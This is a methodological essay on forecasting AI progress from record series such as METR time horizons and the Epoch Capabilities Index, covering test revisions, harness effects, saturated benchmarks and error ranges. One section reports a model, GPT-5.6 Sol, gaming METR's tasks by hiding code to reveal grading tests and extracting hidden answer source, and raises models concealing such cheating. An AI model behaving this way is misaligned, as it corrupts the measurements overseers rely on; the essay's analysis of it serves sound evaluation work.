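A result enters the series only if it beats the previous record. Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were both released on 5 February 2026. According to akimakimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*, METR first estimated the 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours and that of GPT-5.3-Codex at 6.5 hours. The previous record was 6.6 hours, held by GPT-5.2, so only Opus 4.6 enters the series. Poleg, in *The Task Horizon*, applies the same rule to METR's results for 26 models and plots the running maximum by release date.

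The dates a forecaster assigns to models can substantially change the rate of progress she estimates. Suppose two models released a year apart differ by 15 points. If she dates the older one by its release but the newer one by the end of its training, three months before release, the same gain appears to take nine months, and the yearly rate rises from 15 points to 20. She should also avoid using the date a result was published, since METR warns that it may publish a measurement long after starting it.

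Unreleased models raise the same difficulty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes evidence from models that Anthropic uses only internally. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. Using Anthropic's own version of the ECI, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, gives an earlier estimate of about 1.7, which did not include the newest internal models.

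*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) used the same data to redraw the chart with public models only, with one model family only, and with the largest family available at each date. A single jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fitted quite well.

The capability envelope includes internal models by definition, but outsiders rarely see their results. If a series includes internal models only in its last few months, it will steepen for that reason alone. Keeping two separate series is safer, one for public models, dated by release, and one for internal models, dated by the end of training.

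### A short series from the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's tables in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page *GPT-6 Astra* provide a short example. The last column gives the yearly rate of gain since the previous row.

| Model | Release | ECI | Points per year since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9.4 |
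| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 11.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 15.7 |

The table leaves out the records between these four models. One omitted record is GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 159 in spring 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Confirms GPT-5.5 Pro at ECI 159*. A forecaster who has a complete table should include every record, because choosing a few well-known models can make growth look smoother or more uneven than it was.

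The values also come from more than one edition of the index. Epoch re-estimates every score when it adds models or benchmarks, so an old model's score can change even though the model is the same. For example, o1 scores 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. At 15 points a year, that difference is about ten days of progress, which is too little to matter. GPT-5 stays at 150 in every edition because Epoch uses it to fix the scale.

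A change in the scoring rule could distort the series more. Aigazine reports that Epoch used to score a model's different settings separately, and now takes the model's best result across all of them. A forecaster who combined old scores with new ones could mistake this change for progress. She should download the whole table again at each update, and keep the old copy to see which scores changed.

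### When the test or the calculation changes

METR has revised its time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 more than once, though the model itself did not change. The first estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes. In January 2026 METR moved to the larger Time Horizon 1.1 suite, and the estimate rose to 5 hours 20 minutes. By October the figure in METR's data file was about 4.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

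Part of the last revision came from a regularization mistake that METR corrected in March 2026. Regularization keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes when there is little data. METR (2026) says that the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20 per cent and had a smaller effect on earlier models. The horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to about 12, which is the value Cotra (2026) gives in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. If the next record is 16 hours under the corrected method, it will be a 10 per cent improvement on the old figure for Opus 4.6 but an improvement of a third on the corrected figure.

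Because the March error was largest for the most recent results, it also made growth look too fast. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined a different source of error, the uncertainty in how long tasks take people. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, but every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. He could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

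When a new version of a test appears, shifting the old series by the difference between one model's scores on the two versions can be badly wrong. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is an example. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores on version 4.1.1, and Artificial Analysis (2026) gives the results on the version it used in September.

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | September version | Difference |
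|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 | 13.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 | 8.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 | 12.7 |

Placing Sol's score on the old version next to Astra's on the new one would show an eight-point fall between successive OpenAI models, although Astra leads Sol by 0.3 points on the old version and by 6 points on the new one. Shifting the old series doesn't solve the problem, because the shift could be anything from 8 to 14 points, depending on which model is used to connect the versions. The choice of version also affects which models count as records, since Astra shares first place on the new version but doesn't set a record on the old one.

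The sound remedy is to run old models on the new test. METR did this for 14 of the 33 models in the first version of its test. It left out some models because they were no longer available, some because they were far from the frontier, and some, such as GPT-2, because they would have needed a different test set-up. A series built only from the new test therefore covers less of the field's history. The forecaster can show the older results on the same chart, but she should fit a separate trend to them.

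### The same model under two set-ups

A benchmark tests a model together with a harness, the software that gives the model its tasks and tools and manages its memory. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation published the model's scores on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that has memory-management features OpenAI designed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* features the higher figure.

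Claude Opus 5 set the previous record on the test, 30.2 per cent, in July. In log-odds, the scale that suits percentages best, the rise from 30.2 to 99.9 is almost six times as large as the rise from 30.2 to 62.7. The foundation treats the standard harness as the like-for-like comparison, and a series should use it for the same reason. The 99.9 per cent figure still matters to users, who want the best result that a model and its software can achieve together. It belongs in a series where every earlier model was also tested with its best available harness, but nobody has run those tests.

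Smaller adjustments are common. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR modified its harness slightly for OpenAI's o1 models. Such changes can be fair, since a model may fail for reasons unrelated to its ability, but the forecaster should record them.

Safety filters are also part of the set-up. GDPx, a test of long professional tasks by the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers eleven fields, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads it with 12 per cent. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that filters against dangerous requests lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in three fields. Astra comes first when those fields are excluded. If developers tighten their filters over time, a series based on public models will understate the progress of the underlying models.

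### How to count cheating

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in mid-2026, is the clearest example of how much a single scoring decision can change a result. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would judge its final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same harness.

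Tabbit's *METR* lists three estimates of Sol's 50% horizon, none of which METR considers robust:

- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure
- about 71 hours if METR drops the runs with cheating
- over 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

The lowest and highest estimates are 4.6 doublings apart, which is more than two years of progress at one doubling every six months. METR normally counts runs in which the model cheats as failures, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Under that rule, Sol falls just short of Opus 4.6, so it does not enter the series.

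Counting a run as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and nobody knows whether that is true. Dropping the run assumes that Sol would have done as well on that task as on others of the same length, but a model may cheat most where honest work is hardest. Counting it as a success measures how well the model finds weaknesses in tests. A forecaster predicting useful work should keep METR's normal rule and note that 11.3 hours may be too low.

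The forecaster also depends on METR to catch cheating. Software flags suspicious runs and several people review them, but any cheating they miss counts as success. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If newer models hide their cheating better, the record will rise without a matching gain in capability.

### Faulty and leaked test items

SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair real software, was long the standard test of AI programming. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of it, which The Decoder describes in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed, or 27.6 per cent of the set. At least 59.4 per cent of these problems had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's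 problems during training.

These two defects affect scores in opposite directions. The audited problems with faulty tests make up about 16 per cent of the whole set, so a perfect programmer whose solutions failed all of those tests would score only 84 per cent. Leaked solutions raise scores, probably more for newer models, whose training data include more copies of the answers. Record scores on this benchmark can therefore rise because of memorization and then flatten because of faulty tests. Removing the faulty problems afterwards helps only if someone can also rescore the old models without them.

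### When a test runs out

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems launched in July 2025. QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), puts the best score at launch at about 5 per cent. Epoch then corrected errors that affected 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer separate the best models. The two scores are from different versions of the test, so they cannot be used to calculate a growth rate.

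Near the ceiling, a rise from 98 to 99 per cent doubles the odds of success. If each ECI point multiplies the odds by 1.15, that doubling corresponds to five points, or four months of progress at the recent rate. On a set of 43 problems, each problem accounts for 2.3 percentage points, so one lucky answer can look like several months of progress.

A harder version of a test can restore some of the differences between models' scores. On ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, noze reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on the original and 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The lower score doesn't mean that Astra became worse, so the two scores belong in separate series.

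METR's suite has reached its limit too. To find a model's 50% horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the point where the curve crosses 50% depends on a few of them. Cotra adds that human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses. On 8 May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with its warning about values above 16 hours. Anthropic and The Decoder both give the model's horizon as at least 16 hours.

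The right entry for Mythos Preview is therefore "16 hours or more". If the forecaster enters exactly 16 for it and every stronger model, the series becomes flat and shows an apparent slowdown caused by the test. If she leaves these models out, she loses the information that progress continued past 16 hours. When the best estimate is a range, she should keep the range. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a range of 8 minutes to an hour for tasks that Astra answers without writing out its reasoning, because Astra solves nearly the whole suite.

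When Metavert read the data file for METR's chart on 6 October, it showed no logged update after 8 May. METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. Results from such tests don't belong in the Time Horizon 1.1 series. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues uses new tasks, so it should start a separate series. The forecaster can compare the growth rates of the two series but shouldn't append the new values to the old one.

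### Why records run high

Even with a sound test, a list of records is biased upwards. Each measured value is the model's true ability plus an error, and a model is more likely to set a record when its error is positive. The more models someone tests, the larger the largest positive error is likely to be.

If n equally good models have independent, normally distributed errors, the expected best result is

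true value + σ × E(n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the error and E(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. E(5) is 1.16 and E(20) is 1.87. The interval for Opus 4.5 in METR's data file, 2.7 to 10.4 hours, implies a σ of about half a doubling. Suppose every model has a true horizon of four hours. With five models, the record will typically be 6.0 hours, and with twenty it will be 7.6. The rise from 6.0 to 7.6 needs no progress at all, only more testing.

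A record set by luck can also keep better models out of the series. If the series stands at 7.6 hours, a model with a true horizon of five hours will probably not enter it, even if it is better than all twenty models before it. The series then shows a sudden jump and a long pause, even though real progress was steady.

This bias can also distort the growth rate. The interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, implies a σ of about 0.9 doublings, nearly twice the figure for Opus 4.5, so the bias has probably grown as the suite ran out of hard tasks. The calculation overstates the bias in one respect, because all models attempt the same tasks and therefore share part of the error, which doesn't help one model overtake another.

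Missing models have the opposite effect, making the series too low at any date when the best model is absent. METR says its page is not a complete record of the most capable models, and lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a time horizon.

The forecaster can limit these errors by reporting how many models were tested in each period and by tracking the models just below the record. If their scores rise at the same rate as the record, luck is a less likely explanation. The best check is to test the record-holder again and use the second result. METR already runs each model six times on every task, and another round on the same tasks would mainly remove luck in the individual runs. Removing luck in the choice of tasks requires testing the model on new ones.

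### Chaining tests through an index

An index such as the ECI addresses several of these problems. It links old and new tests through models that were run on both, so the series can continue for years even though few of the tests stay useful that long. It also combines many benchmarks, so a lucky result or a faulty set of problems on any one of them has less influence.

A link between tests can be wrong by several points if it is based on one model, as with the three models on the Artificial Analysis index. An index uses many models for each link, which averages out their individual strengths, but the remaining errors accumulate along the chain. If each link has an independent error of one point, a comparison of two models four links apart has an error of about two points.

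An index also can't measure a new model's ability precisely if the model scores close to 100 per cent on every test in it. The estimate then depends on a handful of failures, and the forecaster should mark it as a lower bound, as she would on a single test. Averaging also doesn't remove a fault that many benchmarks share, such as leaked answers. The most useful addition to a chain is therefore a new, harder test on which the best model still fails often, along with several older models' results on that test.

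## Projecting the trend and stating its uncertainty

To project a frontier series, a forecaster needs a starting value and a growth rate. The main difficulty is deciding how far back to look when estimating the rate, and there is no formula for this.

### From a series to a doubling time

Time horizons grow exponentially, so the forecaster first takes their logarithms. Base 2 is convenient because each unit is one doubling, so the slope of the trend line is the number of doublings per year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, or 1.8 and 8.3 in base-2 logarithms.

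The simplest estimate of the slope uses only the first and last records. Those two models came out 986 days apart and their horizons differ by 6.5 doublings, so the doubling time is 151 days. A regression instead uses all the records and finds the line that minimizes the total of their squared distances from it. METR's regression on models released since 2023 gives 131 days. Its line is steeper because the record barely rose during 2023, and most of the later records come from the faster period that followed. The choice of method alone changes the rate by about 15 per cent.

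A doubling time of 131 days means 365/131, or 2.8, doublings a year, which is roughly sevenfold growth. To find when the trend reaches a target, the forecaster calculates

date of target = starting date + doubling time × log₂(target / starting value)

For the ECI she skips the logarithms and fits the line to the scores themselves.

### Temporary errors and lasting shocks

A regression treats each record as a point on the line plus a temporary error, so a new model that lands well above the line hardly changes the forecast for next year. A random walk with drift treats the same surprise as permanent. Each step adds an average gain, called the drift, and a random shock to the previous level, so the forecaster projects from the latest record rather than from the line.

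The difference can amount to years. METR's original study extended its regression line and projected a horizon of 167 hours, a working month, in 2030. One of its main authors still stood by that extrapolation in METR's note of January 2026. But METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. A forecaster who starts from that point and uses the same long-run doubling time of about 196 days reaches 167 hours in February 2028. She assumes that the record, which had risen above the old line, will stay above it.

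Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such a forecast should be. The forecaster averages the last m steps to get the drift, then adds t times that average to the latest value. Her error has two sources. New shocks accumulate, and t independent shocks with standard deviation s have a combined variance of s²t. Her drift is also only an estimate. An average of m steps has a variance of s²/m, and because she applies the same mistaken drift t times, it contributes s²t²/m. Adding the two gives

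variance of the forecast error ≈ s² × (t + t²/m)

With five past steps, the standard deviation of the error is 1.1s one step ahead, 3.2s five steps ahead and 10s twenty steps ahead. New shocks and the error in the estimated rate contribute equally when t equals m, and the error in the rate contributes more when t is larger. The forecaster also has to estimate s from the same few steps, so Farmer and Lafond use Student's t-distribution, which has wider tails than the normal distribution.

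### How well the formula did

Farmer and Lafond collected 66 series of yearly costs, mostly for chemicals but also for energy, computer hardware, consumer goods, food and DNA sequencing, and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. For each series, they treated a past year as the present, estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes, forecast the costs in later years and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This back-test produced 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for no more than 20 years ahead.

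The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond accounted for this with a single correlation parameter, set at 0.63 for every technology, and the formula then matched the size and distribution of the errors. However, they chose that value to fit the errors, and direct estimates from the individual series averaged about 0.25. As a rule of thumb, a forecaster can double the variance, which widens the range by a factor of 1.4.

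Their forecast for solar panels shows how wide an honest range can be. The price had fallen by about 10 per cent a year for 33 years, but they still gave a 5 per cent probability that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

The back-test is the best evidence that extending a trend can come with a reliable error range, but it makes the method look better than it should because Farmer and Lafond used the complete series to decide which technologies were improving. A forecaster in the middle of a series could not have done that. They dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. The technologies they kept also improved more slowly than AI. The cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest to improve, took about ten months to halve, while METR's doubling time for AI since 2023 is a little over four months.

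Adding information about inputs might improve a forecast based on time alone. Wright's law does this by relating a technology's cost to the total quantity ever produced. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared this method with the random walk and found it only slightly more accurate. When one method was far off, the other usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

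### An error range for the ECI

The formula needs steps of equal length, so we take the ECI record at the end of each half-year from the table Epoch AI published in September 2026. From June 2023 to June 2026, the record was 126.2, 126.2, 130.0, 142.7, 147.5, 155.1 and 162.5. The six gains average 6.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.3.

The one-step forecast for the end of 2026 is 168.5. The standard deviation of the error is 4.3 × √(1 + 1/6), or 4.6 points, and a 90 per cent range from Student's t-distribution runs from 159 to 178. Values below 162.5 are impossible, because the record has already reached that level and cannot fall, so the forecaster should cut the range off there. The random walk allows falls as well as rises, which suits costs better than records.

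Epoch's forecast for the same date is 169.9, with a 90 per cent range of 166 to 176, a little over half as wide as the forecaster's. Epoch fits a straight line to the records since September 2024 and assumes that new models will scatter around it as past ones did. Its range is narrower because shocks do not accumulate in that calculation and because the line starts after the most irregular part of the series. In our calculation, two of the six half-years account for nearly nine tenths of the variance: the second half of 2023, when no model beat GPT-4, and the second half of 2024, when the record jumped by 12.7 points. If the forecaster uses only the three half-year gains since then, the standard deviation falls from 4.3 to 1.5 and her range narrows to 164 to 174.

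So the window affects the width of the range as well as its centre. Leaving out 2024 means assuming that the forecast period will contain no such jump and no pause like the one in 2023.

### Three windows for the time horizon

METR's January 2026 release gives doubling times for three windows. Applying each to Opus 4.6's horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes produces very different forecasts.

| Window | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon in February 2027 | Date of a 160-hour horizon |
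|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 43 hours | February 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | 83 hours | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold | 208 hours | January 2027 |

These projections use a starting value from after METR's March 2026 correction but growth rates from before it, which are slightly too fast. The horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, or six doublings. Cutting the last value by 20 per cent would remove a third of a doubling and make the doubling time since 2024 about 5 per cent longer. Poleg gives METR's doubling times from a later results file, which includes models up to April 2026, as about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023. With these, the forecasts for February 2027 become 46 and 85 hours, so the mismatch has little effect on them.

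METR also reports a 95 per cent interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023. This gives a forecast of 58 to 127 hours for February 2027, and the forecasts from both other windows fall outside that range. The interval reflects how much the rate might have differed if METR had drawn different tasks. It does not account for the possibility that 2023 was the wrong year to start, or for a change of pace after the last model. METR gives no interval for the rate since 2024.

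The choice of tasks noticeably affected the projection. On METR's older suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which would give a projection of 122 hours instead of 208. Moving to the new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

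The starting value is uncertain too. METR tried several other curves relating task length to success, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35 per cent. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on a few public AI research tasks. Starting from that figure delays the projected date of a 160-hour horizon by about three months at the middle rate, while the choice of window can change the date by 13 months.

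The full 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans a factor of 12, while the forecasts from the three windows differ by only a factor of 4.8 after one year. But an error in the starting value multiplies every later forecast by the same amount, whereas an error in the rate compounds, so after two years the forecasts from the three windows differ by a factor of 23.

A window can be too short to be useful. A LessWrong post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, points out that the trend is plain over several years but disappears in the noise over shorter periods. Suppose each measured horizon has an error of half a doubling. A rate calculated from two models a year apart then has an error of 0.7 doublings a year, a quarter of the rate. If the models are four years apart, the error is under 0.2.

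Farmer and Lafond also found that longer windows gave better forecasts, up to 16 years, the longest they tested in detail, even though some of their series contain changes of trend. A forecaster should therefore have a good reason for discarding old data. For the month-long job, the window since 2023 gives a sensible central date because it includes both a slow and a fast period, and the other two windows can give plausible early and late dates. The three windows' rates imply horizons of 15, 17 and 19 hours for April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. METR could establish only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours, which does not help to choose between the windows.

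### Six windows for the ECI

We can use the ECI to check which window would have worked. Suppose a forecaster wants to predict the record on 3 September 2026 from the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, almost 13 months earlier, when the record was 150.0. She calculates the rate of increase from an earlier record to GPT-5 and extends it. The scores are from the table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

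| First model in the window | Release | Points per year up to GPT-5 | Forecast for 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 9.2 | 160 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 10.1 | 161 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 17.1 | 168 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 17.7 | 169 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 15.1 | 166 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 12.1 | 163 |

GPT-6 Astra came out on that day and scored 167. The forecast from the window starting with GPT-4 was six points too low, or about five months of progress at the recent pace. The forecast from the window starting in April 2024 was one point too high.

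This is weaker support for short windows than it seems. Epoch later placed a change of trend in April 2024, using data up to December 2025. In August 2025 the forecaster had no such estimate and could have defended any row of the table. The shortest window, from o1, misses by four points because it begins just after a large jump. Neither always using the latest data nor always using the longest series would have led her to the best answer.

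She had some warning that the pace might have changed, but it was easy to dismiss. In March 2025 *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, an earlier version of Kwa and colleagues' study, found that the growth rate of time horizons since 2023 was within 11 per cent of the rate since 2019, so the choice between those two periods barely mattered then. Ten months later, METR's figures for the same two starting years differed by half.

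The test of Epoch's September 2026 trend was easier. The last record in its data dated from 9 June, and Epoch downloaded the data two days before Astra's release. The trend line gives 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90 per cent range of 162.0 to 170.8, and Astra's score was well inside that range.

### Exponential growth, faster growth or steps

Forecasters choose different windows because they disagree about the shape of the curve. If growth is exponential, a long window is best because every record is evidence about the same rate. If growth is faster than exponential, any past rate is too low for predicting future growth. If progress comes in steps, a rate measured across a jump is too high for the slow period that follows, and a rate measured during a slow period is too low once the next jump comes.

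METR fits an exponential to the time horizons. It found that, for models up to March 2025, this matched the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. METR rejects an S-curve because the data show no slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling, so small changes in the early data would produce very different ceilings.

The case for a break in 2024 comes mainly from Epoch. It took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, kept the 17 that set a record, and compared one straight line with two lines joined at a breakpoint. The best fit among 5,000 possible breakpoints was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards. A broken line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch used two scores, AIC and BIC, that penalise extra parameters in the fit. Both scores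 were better for the broken line, and this held in about 90 per cent of randomly resampled versions of the data for AIC and about 80 per cent for BIC.

The speed-up is better established than its size or date. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for the ratio of the two slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the breakpoint runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Applying the same method to METR's time horizons gave a smaller acceleration, of 40 per cent, in October 2024. Epoch did not test whether a smooth curve would explain the data as well as a sudden break.

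In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compared eight trend shapes, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures of capability. Epoch fitted each shape to the early part of a series, predicted the later part, then added one more observation to the fitted data and repeated the process. This method is similar to a back-test and penalises curves that fit the past closely but predict badly. The main comparison used predictions up to six months ahead.

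Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fit best on the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Developers train them heavily by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Their line starts higher and is two to three times as steep. In Epoch's September 2026 update, the ECI rises by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others.

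This result combines a step with a change of rate, and the half-yearly ECI figures show the same pattern. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, longer than any model since. The first reasoning models then raised the record sharply within months, much like a new technique taking over in the earlier example with four S-curves. Since then, new records have come at short intervals and fallen fairly close to a line.

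However, the best-performing shape relies on hindsight, because nobody could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models before they existed. Its good predictions therefore don't show that a forecaster would have foreseen the break. Several curves that steepen smoothly also did well, and Epoch says it cannot determine a precise growth rate. The LessWrong post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes a stronger claim in its title.

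Epoch's fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code, without outside tools. The series contains only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily miss a change in the trend. But the three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best. Performance on tasks that are harder to check may have improved more slowly.

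Lewis raises a related objection in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. Benchmarks depend heavily on the models of their time, so the ECI and the time horizon may share a measurement flaw. If they do, their agreement about 2024 would not be independent confirmation.

One possible fault is in the lengths METR assigns to its long tasks. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times. The rest rely on estimates, and METR thinks many of the longest are probably too high, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. Its rough correction lowers those horizons by 30 per cent, though METR cannot rule out 60 per cent. If this affected only the last of the six doublings since GPT-4o, a 30 per cent reduction would lengthen the doubling time since 2024 by about 9 per cent, and a 60 per cent reduction by 28 per cent. The long-run doubling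 time is more than twice the recent one, so overestimated task lengths could explain only part of the difference. Lewis suspects more broadly that developers have become better at training for the kind of task that appears in benchmarks. This is harder to test, but the WeirdML result is consistent with it.

Even people who accept the faster rate disagree about how long it will last. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, another LessWrong post, predicts that the pace will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending and can no longer grow as quickly as it did from a small base. Others see signs of further acceleration, such as METR's estimate for Anthropic's models since October 2025.

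Public models do not clearly show whether progress has accelerated. If we split Epoch's reasoning-model records at GPT-5 Pro, in October 2025, the ECI rose by 12.8 points a year before that date and by 18.4 points a year after it, up to Astra. If we split them at GPT-5.2 Pro, two months later, the rates are 14.8 and 16.4. Most of the apparent acceleration in the first split arises because GPT-5 Pro scored about two points below the trend.

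There is also a theoretical argument that time horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially. A system that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, and exponential growth never reaches infinity in finite time. METR calls this a good argument in its January note but adds that there is little data on how strong the effect will be.

The effect matters more the further away the target is. Suppose the next doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The 160-hour horizon then arrives after 14 months instead of 16. But the doubling times now add up to a finite total, 131/0.1 or 1,310 days, so the horizon becomes infinite in 3.6 years. If each doubling takes only 5 per cent less time, this happens in 7.2 years, and if the doubling time stays constant, it never happens. Forecasters could hardly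 distinguish these cases using the records so far. According to METR, changing only the parameter that controls this effect can move the arrival of an AI that automates programming from 2028 to 2050 in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

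## Checking the projection against limits and breaks

A forecaster can't tell from the trend calculation alone that a trend is about to end. She has to look for warnings elsewhere, in physical limits, the supply of money and materials, what users will pay for, and decisions that could stop the work or speed it up. Earlier forecasters extended some well-known envelopes too far, and their mistakes suggest what to check.

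### Top speed

In 1953, staff at the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the top speed of vehicles against time. *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, a 1961 essay by the rocket engineer and science fiction writer G. Harry Stine, says Air Force officers used the curve to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital velocity late in 1957 and escape velocity shortly afterwards. Sputnik went into orbit in October 1957, and the Soviet probe Luna 1 exceeded escape velocity in January 1959. Stine was writing after Sputnik, so he may have remembered the forecast as more exact than it was. Still, the pooled opinions of scientists did much worse. Based on them, *Look* magazine expected at the start of 1958 that the first crewed satellite would come between 1970 and 1980. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961.

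Stine then extended the curve himself. It rose faster than an exponential, and he concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982". The historian Henry Adams had made a similar forecast in 1909. Starting from the doubling rate of coal extraction, Adams expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025, as Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable*.

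The crew of Apollo 10 set the human speed record in 1969 and still hold it. In April 2026 the Artemis II astronauts returned from the Moon at 24,664 miles per hour, 130 short of the record, according to NDTV's *We Came In Fast And Hot*. They did break the distance record by travelling 252,756 miles from Earth, according to OPB's *Artemis II astronauts return from moon with a splashdown* (2026).

An ordinary exponential projection would have failed too. Stine gives 128 miles per hour for a train in 1905, and top speed doubled every 8.4 years from then until the Apollo 10 record. Extending that rate to 2026 gives 2.7 million miles per hour, about 110 times the speed of Artemis II. The Technium reproduces a chart of the plateau that George Whitesides showed when he was head of the space-tourism company Virgin Galactic. He noted that a vehicle would reach the speed of light by 2060 if the old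 tenfold increases resumed.

Including uncrewed vehicles raises the top speed, but it still falls behind the old trend line. NASA's Parker Solar Probe has reached 394,736 miles per hour, according to IFLScience's *Artemis II was expected to break several records*, with help from the gravity of Venus. The trend line passes that speed in 2003, fifteen years before the probe's launch. It is also doubtful whether the probe belongs in the series, because it gets most of its speed by falling towards the Sun, which would not help a traveller.

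Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, blames the failure on the curve, which he says joins four or five separate histories. But every envelope curve does that, including those that held for decades. His other objection, the energy required, is stronger. By the standard formula, the 100-ton ship in his example, travelling at 99.99 per cent of the speed of light, would have about 6 × 10²³ joules of kinetic energy, roughly a thousand years of the world's current energy use. Stine answered this with a trend curve for energy, which projected that by 1981 one person would control as much as the Sun produces. He was defending one extrapolation with another that depended on the same assumption, so their agreement was very weak evidence.

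### A lower limit than the physical one

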